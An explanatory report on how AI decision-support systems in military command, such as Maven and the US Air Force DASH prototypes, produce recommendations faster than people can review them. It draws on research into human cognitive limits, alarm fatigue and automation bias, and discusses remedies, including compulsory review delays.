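# Matching machine decision speed to human capacity in AI-enabled command systems

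## Why AI command systems produce recommendations faster than people can review them

A military commander has the authority to give a force its orders and is responsible for the results. Above the smallest units, commanders rely on a staff of officers and specialists who collect reports, work out options, write the orders and track the results. Armed forces call these people, procedures and equipment command and control. In the past few years, the United States, Israel and Ukraine have added artificial intelligence to their command and control, and China is experimenting with doing so. Much of this AI consists of AI decision-support systems, software that gathers data and offers a person assessments, targets or options but formally leaves the decision to that person.

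AI command systems can propose a target or a plan in seconds. The person who has to approve it still needs longer than that to read it, compare it with other information and look for mistakes. When proposals arrive faster than people can judge them, either the proposals wait, people judge them less carefully, or most of them never reach a person.

Military writers often describe decision-making as a cycle of four steps, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd named observe, orient, decide and act. A radar picks up an aircraft (observe), the crew works out that it is hostile and heading for a base (orient), the commander chooses to intercept it (decide), and fighters take off (act). Their reports begin the next round. Much of the military interest in AI comes from the hope of completing this cycle faster, and with fewer mistakes, than an opponent. Speeding up one step, though, mostly moves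 the delay to another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) give an example from the artillery in *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Maven Smart System, the best-known AI decision-support system in the US military, has made the Army so much quicker at choosing and assigning targets that its guns will run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Human approval causes much the same delay when AI produces recommendations faster than people can review them.

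### From sensor data to a fire order

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system by six functions, which an artillery strike can illustrate. The system *ingests* data (satellite images, intelligence reports, the positions of friendly units and social media) into one continuously updated store. It *generates* information for a particular user. For the officer in charge of a corps's artillery, that means likely threats, their priority and the units best able to engage them. It *enables* users to build their own displays and workflows. Once a person has approved a strike, it *automates* the steps that follow, such as writing the order in the right format and sending it. It *shares* its data with other headquarters, leaving out whatever the recipient isn't cleared to see. And it *interfaces* with older military systems, so nobody has to retype a target's coordinates into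 the computer that controls the guns.

Nearly all of this removes waiting and manual work from the chain. The software can help with the approval step in the middle by presenting the evidence clearly, but a person still has to make the judgment.

A decision-support system gives advice that a person may accept, revise or reject. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) uses "autonomous weapon", by contrast, to mean a weapon that can select and attack targets with no further human action once someone has activated it. A human is *in the loop* (the decision cycle) when the system cannot act until that person approves, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. Maven keeps a human in the loop because it transmits a fire order only after human approval. Since the 1980s, the Patriot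 and Aegis air-defence systems have been able to engage incoming missiles automatically once operators switch that mode on. An operator who then watches and can intervene is on the loop.

When reviewers are overloaded, a system with a human in the loop delays each action until someone reads the recommendation, so a target may escape or a warning may come too late. With a human on the loop, the recommended action goes ahead without review.

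### The arithmetic of review

How many reviewers a system needs depends on two quantities. The arrival rate is the number of items per hour that reach the reviewers. The review time is how long a person spends judging one item before approving, changing or rejecting it. With the review time in hours,

*workload per reviewer = (arrival rate × review time) ÷ number of reviewers*

Suppose that 60 proposed targets arrive every hour and each takes two minutes to judge, creating two hours of work every hour. With three reviewers, each would be busy for 40 minutes of the hour, a workload of 0.67. (Below 1, workload equals utilisation, the share of working time in which a person is busy.) A single reviewer would have a workload of 2 and could judge only 30 of the 60 targets each hour, so 240 would be waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. The backlog keeps growing as long as the workload stays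 above 1.

The formula assumes that somebody reviews every item and that review time stays constant. Either assumption can fail in a real headquarters. If the single reviewer cuts the time per item from two minutes to fifteen seconds, the workload falls from 2 to 0.25 and the queue disappears, with no change to the machine or the staffing. However, a count of cleared items doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the targets in a useful sense.

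### DASH 2: 6,000 solutions in an hour

In July 2025, the US Air Force held DASH 2, the second of its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming. Six companies and one military team had two weeks to write software for "match effectors", the task of choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an engagement, did the task with and without the software. According to initial results in the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds, and two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour.

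That is about 300 solutions per problem. If a person spent 30 seconds on each, which is a short time to check a weapon against a target, the weather and the risk to civilians, one vendor's output for the hour would take 50 person-hours to review. Keeping up would require 50 reviewers working without a pause. Ten reviewers would each have five hours of work to do in one hour and would leave 4,800 solutions unread. Even at ten seconds per solution, the review would take nearly 17 person-hours.

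A battle manager with 20 targets needs 20 good recommendations and perhaps a few spares, so nobody has to read everything the system produces. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the tools could rank their own recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation, and battle managers chose from ranked lists, often with reasons attached. At 30 seconds per recommendation, one person can read the top three for each of 20 targets in half an hour.

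But when a person sees only three of 300 solutions, the ranking has already made most of the choice. Either the vendor's software picks the three, as in Las Vegas, or a staff member does and has to review all 300. A good shortlist needs a sound ranking rule and sound solutions to rank, and the solutions in DASH 2 were uneven. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said that about 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude gave an example of this kind of error: the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. If a fault like that affects the first option on a list, it may well affect the second and third, so three options can be less of a safeguard than they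 look.

Accounts of the speed gain in DASH 2 differ. Ohlund put it at sixteen-fold. Claude said the machines took eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference, while an airman who took part put the unaided process at about ten minutes. Claude also counted ten machine options against three human ones, but the official release says the machines produced thirty times as many options as people did. The officers were probably counting different things, perhaps options for a single problem in one case and an hour's total in the other. Even by the lowest figures, a battle manager receives three times as many options in a small fraction of the time.

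### DASH 3: plans that beat the planners

A staff cannot easily ignore the extra output, because DASH 3, in September 2025, suggests that much of it is usable. DASH 3 looked at courses of action, the proposed plans for dealing with a military problem from which a commander may choose. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written by Henley for an Air Force public affairs office, reported that the software generated such plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. It also reported that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people produced.

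The comparison favours the machines in several ways, most of which Ohlund described in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift at sea. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified approximations of the data they knew, after a briefing package of about 20 pages that people often misremembered under the deliberate pressure of the experiment. The 97% is the result for the best of several tools, and its developers had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance beforehand so that the algorithm could process them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and generating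 courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so human operators entered effects such as airfield closures by hand. The 97% score is therefore weak evidence that the cloud problem from DASH 2 had gone away.

For review, the main limitation of the published scores is that they compare people and machines at writing plans and don't measure how well people check a plan that a machine has written. An airman who could not have drawn up the plan in 19 minutes may still notice that it sends a tanker to a closed airfield. Plans from a high-scoring machine also still need checking, because an error rate of 3% in a batch of 6,000 means 180 bad plans, with nothing to mark them as bad.

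In a May 2026 experiment, the Air Force linked three kinds of tool into one workflow to identify what was out there, match weapons and other capabilities to it, and generate courses of action. An air battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) said that one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they finished five or six in that time. That is roughly ten minutes each. If the software took seconds, as it had in DASH 2, people presumably spent most of those ten minutes reading, choosing and passing on the result. This is one officer's estimate, but it fits the artillery example, with a single step becoming perhaps a hundred times faster and the whole job five or six times faster.

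The human share is likely to grow. After a further DASH in July 2026, Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). A reviewer can check a fuel calculation against a table but has no such reference for what an enemy commander will do next, and a CSET report on the limits of decision-support systems treats that uncertainty as something no system can fully remove. Operators already struggle with the present load, which Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, described in December 2026 as "literally overwhelming the ability of our operators in real time" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*).

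### Twenty people and two thousand

Unlike the DASH tools, which were prototypes, Maven Smart System is in service across the US military, which has used it in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven grew out of an earlier shortage of people to review imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes drones that filmed Iraq and Afghanistan around the clock with nobody free to watch the footage. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS, the Washington research institute that published the paper, that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of Maxar's imagery. Maven's computer-vision models now examine the imagery first and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, and analysts validate the labels. The shortage is now of people to judge what the software finds, rather than people to look through the imagery.

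An often repeated claim about Maven is that 20 people using it did targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. The fullest early account is Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), which examines how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. The study draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and on observation of one development exercise. Probasco wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". By May 2025, the head of the agency that runs part of the Maven programme was saying that the corps could "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell (Breaking Defense, *AI ‘unchained’*, 2025).

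The claim compares an exercise with a war, and Probasco gives no measure to show that the two cells performed comparably. The 2,000 may also include many people who supported the larger cell without belonging to it. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes a targeting cell that had to work with the other planners in its air operations centre before any attack could go ahead. A large saving in labour is plausible, but this comparison does not establish a ratio of exactly a hundred to one.

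If a hundredth of the people produce the same output, each is responsible for a hundred times as many targets. Probasco also reports an Army goal for firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, where a decision means choosing or dismissing a target. Twenty people sharing that work equally, without a break, would have 72 seconds for each target, or 36 if two of them had to agree. That might be plenty of time to assess a tank in open desert, but it is very little for a house.

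### Inherent and induced scarcity of time

Reviewers can be short of time for two reasons, which Amoroso and colleagues call inherent and induced scarcity. Scarcity is inherent when events set a deadline that superiors cannot extend. For example, a nuclear-armed missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Scarcity is induced when superiors press people to keep pace with the machine, as the three authors conclude happened in Israeli targeting in Gaza, based on press reports.

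In the inherent case, Amoroso and colleagues doubt the common proposal that AI would give leaders longer to think by recognising a launch sooner, because someone must first find out whether the warning is true. A good average record in tests does not show whether a particular alarm is one of the rare false ones. Machine-learning systems sometimes make mistakes that no human observer would make, and they are often too opaque for anyone to trace the reason for an alarm quickly. If the software saves four minutes and checking its answer takes five, leaders lose a minute. Amoroso and colleagues offer no measurements, so they show only that checking can cancel the gain, not that it always will. If a second sensor could confirm the alarm at once, leaders would keep most of the four minutes.

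Induced scarcity is easier to overlook, because a deadline someone has chosen feels the same to the reviewer as one imposed by events. Air strike planning shows how much military timetables depend on convention. US joint doctrine allows 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the day's missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say this timetable dates from the Vietnam War and has lasted because the planning is complex and the tools are limited. They argue that AI could shorten it considerably. Commanders would then choose the new length, and with it how much time their staffs have for judgement, just as the Army chose its figure of 1,000 decisions an hour.

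Many cases fall between induced and inherent scarcity of time. A mobile missile launcher may drive off in ten minutes, and an opponent with faster staff work may force the pace of a whole campaign. Commanders who demand speed usually have cases like these in mind, though it is disputed whether the speed is worth its drawbacks. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because a commander can relieve induced scarcity with an order, but when scarcity is inherent, the force can rely only on what it prepared beforehand.

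### Three places to intervene

An armed force could add reviewers until the workload fell below 1. DASH 2 would have needed 50 reviewers per vendor if each item took 30 seconds to review, which would cancel the staff reductions that make the software attractive. The other remedies change the machine's output, the channel between machine and person, or the person's role.

Designers can slow the system by capping the number of recommendations it makes per hour, or by requiring a minimum review time between a recommendation and the action it proposes. Either way, the force gives up some speed.

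The channel is everything between the machine's full output and the reviewer's screen. The machine can run at full speed while software or another staff member ranks its recommendations, groups them and holds some back, so that the reviewer receives only as many as a person can judge. The ranked lists in DASH 2 were one example, and they had the problem already described, because a reviewer cannot object to an option that never appeared.

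For some decisions, changing the person's role removes item-by-item review. The commander decides in advance which kinds of target, which area, which hours and how much risk to civilians are acceptable, and the machine works within those limits. The rate at which recommendations arrive then hardly matters, because the commander has judged the rule rather than each case. CSET recommends a related but more cautious approach, in which commanders set the time, place and context for using a decision-support system at all.

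## What limits a person reviewing machine recommendations

Slowing a machine, filtering its output and replacing case-by-case review with rules all require an estimate of how much one person can judge. Psychologists have measured several limits on human judgment, mostly with laboratory tasks that last a second or two. Someone deciding whether to approve a strike may take a minute or more and can consult records and colleagues, so some of the best-measured limits matter less in a headquarters than others that are much harder to measure.

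### Working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep in mind and use at once. A reviewer uses it to remember a target's position while reading about nearby buildings. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), the psychologist George Miller reported that people who hear a list once can usually repeat about seven items. The number depends little on how much information each item carries. In one experiment he described, people could repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones) or about five one-syllable words, although each word, drawn from a list of 1,000, carried roughly ten times as much information as a binary digit.

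Miller concluded that short-term memory holds a fixed number of *chunks*, or familiar units, and that people can learn to pack more into each one. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised renaming groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5, until he could repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. An experienced intelligence officer does something similar when recognising a radar, three launchers and a command vehicle as one air-defence battery.

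Seven is probably too high for material that people can't group or rehearse. After reviewing a wide range of experiments, Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, put the average at about four chunks. One common test shows a person some coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and asks whether a particular square has changed colour. If the person remembers *k* of the *N* squares and guesses about the rest, then

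*k = N × (hit rate + correct-rejection rate − 1)*

The hit rate is the share of real changes the person notices, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of unchanged squares the person recognises as unchanged. Someone who scores 75% on both when shown eight squares has remembered four of them.

Psychologists still disagree about how much working memory can hold. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, list estimates from five to more than six. They compared the squares test with another that tends to give higher scores, and concluded that both measure the same capacity. The scores differed by one unit, which they think people use in the squares test to remember what to do. When experimenters prevent people from silently repeating the items, recall drops to about three chunks, according to work by Chen and Cowan described in *Colors, characters, locations,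 and shapes* (2026).

Comparing three courses of action on speed, fuel, ammunition, risk to the crews and harm to civilians takes fifteen separate judgements, which is more than a reviewer can hold in mind whether the limit is three items or seven. Unless the reviewer writes them down or the screen shows them side by side, some will be missing from the comparison.

### One decision at a time

People also have trouble making two decisions at once, even trivial ones. In 1931 Telford showed that when two signals arrive close together and a person must respond to each, the second response is often slow. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews later experiments, in which the closer together the signals came, the longer people took to respond to the second. In many of them, each millisecond cut from the gap added almost a millisecond to the response time. Pashler attributes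 this to a bottleneck in the middle of each task. A person can see the second signal while still dealing with the first, but can't choose the second response until they have chosen the first. The delay can reach half a second or more, which *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* (2022) equates to about seven extra metres of braking distance at 30 miles per hour.

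The bottleneck may not be as fixed as it seemed in 1994. Practice shortens the delay without eliminating it, and some psychologists think people divide a limited capacity between the two tasks instead of finishing one first. *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* (den Otter, Dame and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed brain recordings from an experiment in which 24 people identified a colour and then a tone. The order of the mental steps varied between people and between trials, which is hard to reconcile with a rigid bottleneck. But this doesn't mean people can do both tasks at full speed.

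Changing tasks takes extra time even when the tasks don't overlap. *Multitasking* (2018) describes a design by Rogers and Monsell in which people do two tasks in the order AABBAABB, such as judging a digit's size and then whether it is odd or even. The experimenter compares responses just after a change of task with responses just after a repeat. One experiment in *Practice and Preparation Time Facilitate System-Switching in Perceptual Categorization* (2017) found an average difference of 168 milliseconds. *Does preparation generate the cost of task switching?* (2025) notes that part of the delay often remains even when people have a long time to prepare.

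These delays are tiny compared with a two-minute review. A reviewer who switched tasks 60 times an hour would lose about ten seconds. Much more time probably goes into working out what the new case is about, what someone has already checked and what has changed since. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call this cognitive reorientation. They could not measure it in their drone experiment, because mouse movements showed which drone an operator had selected but not when the operator had understood its problem.

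In a later NASA study, *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson used data from ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones. The time a pilot took to send a first new route helped predict the workload that pilot reported, which the researchers took as a sign that reorientation adds to workload. But that time also included working out the route. COVID-19 restrictions also meant that the pilots had to dictate their commands to a researcher over a video link, which added delay.

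### Choosing among more options

When a person has only one decision to make, the time it takes depends partly on the number of options. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever of several lamps lit up, and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman showed the next year that uncertainty matters as well as number, since people respond faster to signals they have reason to expect. For *n* equally likely options, the Hick-Hyman law is

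*RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)*

Here *RT* is reaction time, *a* is the time needed to see the signal and move the hand, and *b* is the time added by each unit of uncertainty. Hick added the 1 because a person must allow for the possibility that no lamp has lit. Suppose *a* is 0.2 seconds and *b* is 0.15 seconds, which are plausible values for lamps and keys. With two options the law gives 0.2 + 0.15 × 1.58, or about 0.44 seconds. With 30 options it gives 0.2 + 0.15 × 4.95, or about 0.94 seconds, which is only about twice as long for fifteen times as many options.

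A staff officer choosing among 30 plans can't discard half of them at a glance, because each may be good or bad for its own reasons and someone has to read it to find out. At two minutes per plan, two plans take four minutes and 30 take an hour. In Hick's experiment, response times grew more slowly, roughly as if people could rule out half the remaining keys at each step. But those people already knew which key went with which lamp, so the result doesn't mean commanders could ask for 30 plans instead of two with little loss of time.

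The law is a better guide when the options are familiar and the signal determines the right one, as when an air-defence operator picks from a set of rehearsed responses. Even then, practice can make it less accurate. Mowbray and Rhoades reported in 1959 that after very long training a person could respond about as quickly with four options as with two.

### How accuracy grows with time

A reviewer who is short of time can decide sooner and accept more mistakes. Psychologists describe this trade-off with a speed-accuracy curve, which plots accuracy against the time a person spends on a decision. Accuracy stays low until the person has gathered enough evidence, then climbs steeply, then flattens as further time adds less and less. A logistic function has this shape:

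*accuracy(t) = g + (m − g) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))*

In this formula, *g* is the accuracy of a guess, *m* is the best accuracy the person could reach with unlimited time, *t₀* is the time at which accuracy is halfway between *g* and *m*, and *k* sets how steeply accuracy rises.

In an invented example, a reviewer is right half the time by guessing and at most 95% of the time, with *t₀* at 60 seconds and *k* at 0.1 per second.

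| Time per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 50.5% |
| 30 seconds | 52% |
| 60 seconds | 72.5% |
| 90 seconds | 93% |
| 120 seconds | 95% |

Cutting review time from 120 seconds to 90 lowers accuracy by two percentage points, and cutting it to 60 lowers accuracy by about twenty more. A reviewer who went from two minutes to fifteen seconds, as in the earlier example of a vanishing queue, would do little better than chance.

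The example depends on half the proposals being valid. If 97% are valid, as with the best tool's plans in DASH 3, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 97% of the time but catches none of the invalid proposals. The useful measure to plot against time for machine recommendations is therefore how well the reviewer tells valid proposals from invalid ones.

The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff brought into psychology in 1978, offers an explanation for the trade-off between speed and accuracy. It represents a choice between two answers as a running tally of evidence. Each new piece pushes the tally towards one answer or the other, with much random variation, and the person responds when the tally reaches the threshold for either answer. Clear evidence moves the tally quickly towards the correct answer. A person in a hurry sets the thresholds closer together, which speeds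 up the decision but makes random variation more likely to carry the tally to the wrong answer.

The model works well for quick judgements, such as whether most of the dots on a screen are moving left or right, where new evidence arrives constantly. But a reviewer usually has to look for evidence, and may have read everything in the file after 40 seconds. A second minute then helps only if the reviewer uses it to think again or look elsewhere. Researchers have tested separately whether people with AI advice use extra time this way.

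### Situation awareness and busy operators

A person may have plenty of time to make a decision and still not realise that one is needed. Situation awareness is perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An air-defence officer might perceive a new radar track, understand that it is an airliner off course, and expect it to enter a firing zone in three minutes. Mistakes in perception are particularly hard to correct because the officer doesn't know they have happened.

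Cummings and Mitchell tried to measure what such lapses do to the number of drones one person can manage. The work is a form of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and steps in when needed while machines carry out the steps. An older formula divides neglect time, how long a drone can safely go without attention, by interaction time, how long the operator needs to deal with it, and adds one. A drone that needs two minutes of attention after every ten minutes alone would allow one operator to handle six. Cummings and Mitchell added the time drones spend waiting for the operator:

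*number of drones = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

With three minutes of waiting, the same operator can handle only three drones.

To estimate how long drones wait for an operator's attention, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Each person worked with one of four levels of automated help in two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that called for a new plan and the other with 13. Waiting averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator had apparently not noticed a problem. Including all the waiting lowered their estimates of how many drones a person could control in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of help. The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator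 objected within 30 seconds.

Those percentages are rough because there were three people at each level of help. Cummings and Mitchell also counted an operator as unaware whenever a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so some of the time they counted may have been silent thinking. Still, unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. A calculation based only on arrival rate and review time omits this delay.

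*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports a larger experiment, in which 74 participants supervised a mixed group of simulated unmanned vehicles. Busier operators left vehicles waiting longer because they were slower to switch their attention. Adding this relation to a computer simulation of the task made it match the participants' results more closely and give better predictions for other combinations of vehicles. If people reviewing targets behave the same way, staffing based on performance during a quiet shift will be too low for a busy one.

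Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The three reviewers who shared 60 targets an hour in the earlier example would be busy 67% of the time, just below that level. The 70% figure is a sensible starting point for planning, but the limit may be lower or higher for a person approving strikes than for a person redirecting drones.

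### Information overload and the inverted U

Information overload occurs when more information makes a person's decisions worse or later. Siegfried Streufert and his colleagues produced some of the best-known evidence for it in the 1960s. *Human Information Processing* (Schroder, Driver and Streufert, 1967) brings this evidence together. In their experiments, small teams commanded forces in a simulated conflict and received messages about its progress. The teams believed their decisions affected events, but the experimenters had written the messages beforehand so they could control how many arrived, from two to 25 per half-hour.

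Streufert's teams did their most connected planning, in which one action prepares for a later one, when they received about ten messages per half-hour. At higher rates, they planned less and reacted more to whatever had just arrived. Few headquarters would consider one message every three minutes a heavy load, but the figure is specific to that game and its messages. A more useful finding for command is that overloaded teams stayed busy and kept issuing orders, so a count of decisions would not have revealed the problem. However, Streufert mainly measured how well decisions fitted together, which does not show whether a plan was good.

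Streufert's results form an inverted U, with the best planning at a moderate load. Writers on workload often present this shape as an instance of the Yerkes-Dodson law, which rests on weak evidence. In 1908 Robert Yerkes and John Dodson used electric shocks to train mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one. When the boxes were hard to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks. When the difference was obvious, they learned faster as the shocks got stronger. Each group contained only a few mice, and the experiment measured learning under punishment, not how trained staff perform under a heavy workload.

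In *Yerkes-Dodson: A Law for All Seasons* (1994), Karl Halvor Teigen traced how psychologists later restated the result as a law about motivation, anxiety, arousal and stress. Such an adaptable curve is hard to refute. If performance falls as load rises, one can say the person was past the peak, and if it improves, that the person hadn't reached it. Each side of the curve therefore needs its own evidence. The results from Streufert's teams and the drone operators support the claim that too much work harms performance, but the evidence that too little work does so is mixed.

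Idleness probably makes reviewers less attentive. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes military drone missions as often monotonous, leaving operators tired, bored and easily distracted. It cites an experiment by Gunn and colleagues in which people monitoring a simulated drone system became less vigilant over time. Psychologists disagree about why. Hancock blames dull laboratory displays that give people little control, while Warm and his colleagues argue that automation makes lapses more likely however good the display, because it leaves people watching instead of acting.

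*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 30 people each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones with the operator's approval. The software asked for a decision on a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Required tasks took up an average of 1.87% of the operators' time, but the operators found extra work and were busy for 11.4% of it. Video recordings showed that they spent 44% of the session distracted, whether reading, checking email or talking with their backs to the screen.

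Some participants still did very well. The best performer concentrated on the screen for 75% of the session. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant but turned back to the screen about 42 times an hour. The published version of the study, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), reports that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

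Hart compared these results with an earlier experiment at a moderate workload, and the low-workload sessions produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of the low-workload group destroyed every hostile target, which nobody in the moderate group managed, but five people destroyed none. The comparison is uneven because the low-workload group had four hours to destroy two hostile targets, while the moderate group had ten minutes to destroy five.

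Hart concluded that the Yerkes-Dodson curve does not hold at low workload in this kind of job. The experiment can't establish that, because all three groups kept themselves about equally busy however much work the software gave them. Elsewhere in the thesis, Hart acknowledges that the design "neither confirmed nor disconfirmed" the low end of the curve. The result does show that some people can cope with hours of boredom by checking back often. That may be good enough when a target stays on the map until someone finds it, but looking away is riskier when a missile warning allows only a few minutes to respond.

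### Alarm fatigue and automation bias

A long run of false alarms can make people ignore a real one. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures on this problem, known as alarm fatigue, from computer security and hospitals. The security figures come from a 2023 report by Vectra AI, which sells software for detecting attacks and so has a commercial interest in large numbers. The report found that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false positives. If those figures are right and teams ignored alerts at random, the average team would have missed about 500 genuine ones a day, but teams don't choose at random.

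Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Burdick and colleagues, which reports that 85% to 99.4% of hospital alarms are invalid, depending on the setting. They also cite a 2012 review by Cvach, which reports up to 350 alarms per bed per day in intensive care, or about one every four minutes. If both figures applied to the same bed, between about two and 52 of the day's alarms would be valid. In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when they had recently heard more alarms that needed no action.

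Ignoring a type of alarm that is nearly always false is a reasonable way to save time, so the habit is hard to break. Conklin and colleagues describe how this habit might develop on a submarine, where a sailor who also runs the combat control system would watch a display covering nearly a thousand networked devices. A sign that an intruder controls a computer appears in the same list as a notice about printer firmware. The crew can't repair some faults at sea, so those alerts never clear, and the sailor gradually stops reading the list. They did not test this scenario, but it follows the pattern in the hospital research.

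A machine's good record encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong advice when it contradicted instruments they knew to be reliable. On these monitoring tasks, they did worse than students without the aid.

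The two mistakes call for different precautions. A reviewer of security alerts needs fewer false alarms. A reviewer of plans from a tool that is right 97% of the time will see about 32 good plans for every bad one, so they need some reason to keep checking the plans.

### What training, teams and displays can change

Training helps most with the limits that depend on familiarity. It lets people fit more into each chunk of memory, shortens the delay between two decisions and makes rehearsed choices faster. Experts may not need to compare many options. In the 1980s Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders and found that they usually recognised the kind of fire they faced, thought of one workable response and checked it mentally. This skill depends on the new case resembling old ones, so it should help least when a machine proposes a plan that no experienced officer would have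 considered.

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 research review that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that neither training nor instructions prevent it.

A larger team can assign one member to watch for new problems while the others review recommendations, which should help with the long waits that went unnoticed in the drone experiment. A second reviewer is less useful for catching the machine's errors if both people see the same recommendation on the same screen. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals.

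Displays that set options side by side can reduce how much a reviewer has to remember, but the drone experiment shows that a design's effects are hard to predict. Cummings and Mitchell gave some operators a table of mission times and others the same information as a coloured timeline. The timeline alone did not measurably shorten the time operators took to solve a problem after turning to it. Operators solved individual problems faster with another version of the timeline, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes to relieve them. But they spent so much time trying to perfect the schedule that they overlooked other problems, and in the busier session their drones waited in queues about as long as those of operators who had only the table.

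## The view that machines should wait for people

Training, extra staff and better displays help a reviewer only up to a point, so some writers on military AI would slow the machine until a person can judge its advice. They reason that the law of war requires human judgment before an attack, and that judgment takes time. They argue that commanders under pressure for results won't protect that time unless they have to, so they want the delay built into the software or required by law, where a busy headquarters can't quietly drop it.

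### Why a delay would have to be compulsory

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, makes the legal case for this view. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* holds that people must make the legal judgments behind an attack, such as whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander may consult software but remains responsible. A single system's output is unlikely to be enough to decide whether a target is lawful. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council in November 2026 that no weapon or technology should take the fighting out of human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

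AI can also increase the time each judgment needs. In a study the ICRC commissioned, Arthur Holland Michel pointed out that one complex system can merge several analyses that each used to involve a person. Suppose one analyst identifies a vehicle, a second confirms that it is hostile and a third estimates the blast damage. Each has a chance to notice a mistake. If software does all three jobs, the one remaining person can only accept or refuse the combined result, and checking it properly should take longer than any of the three separate checks.

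Amoroso and colleagues cite reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Israeli targeting in Gaza as evidence that commands don't protect review time. The reports relied largely on anonymous Israeli sources. According to them, automation increased the number of targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged people by how many targets they generated. Another reported spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a system called Lavender, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and describes its systems as tools for analysts.

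Amoroso and colleagues add that individual reviewers have their own reasons to approve the machine's recommendations. An officer who wrongly overrides the machine takes the blame personally, but one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the AI. More time alone wouldn't change that, although reviewers could no longer use lack of time as an excuse.

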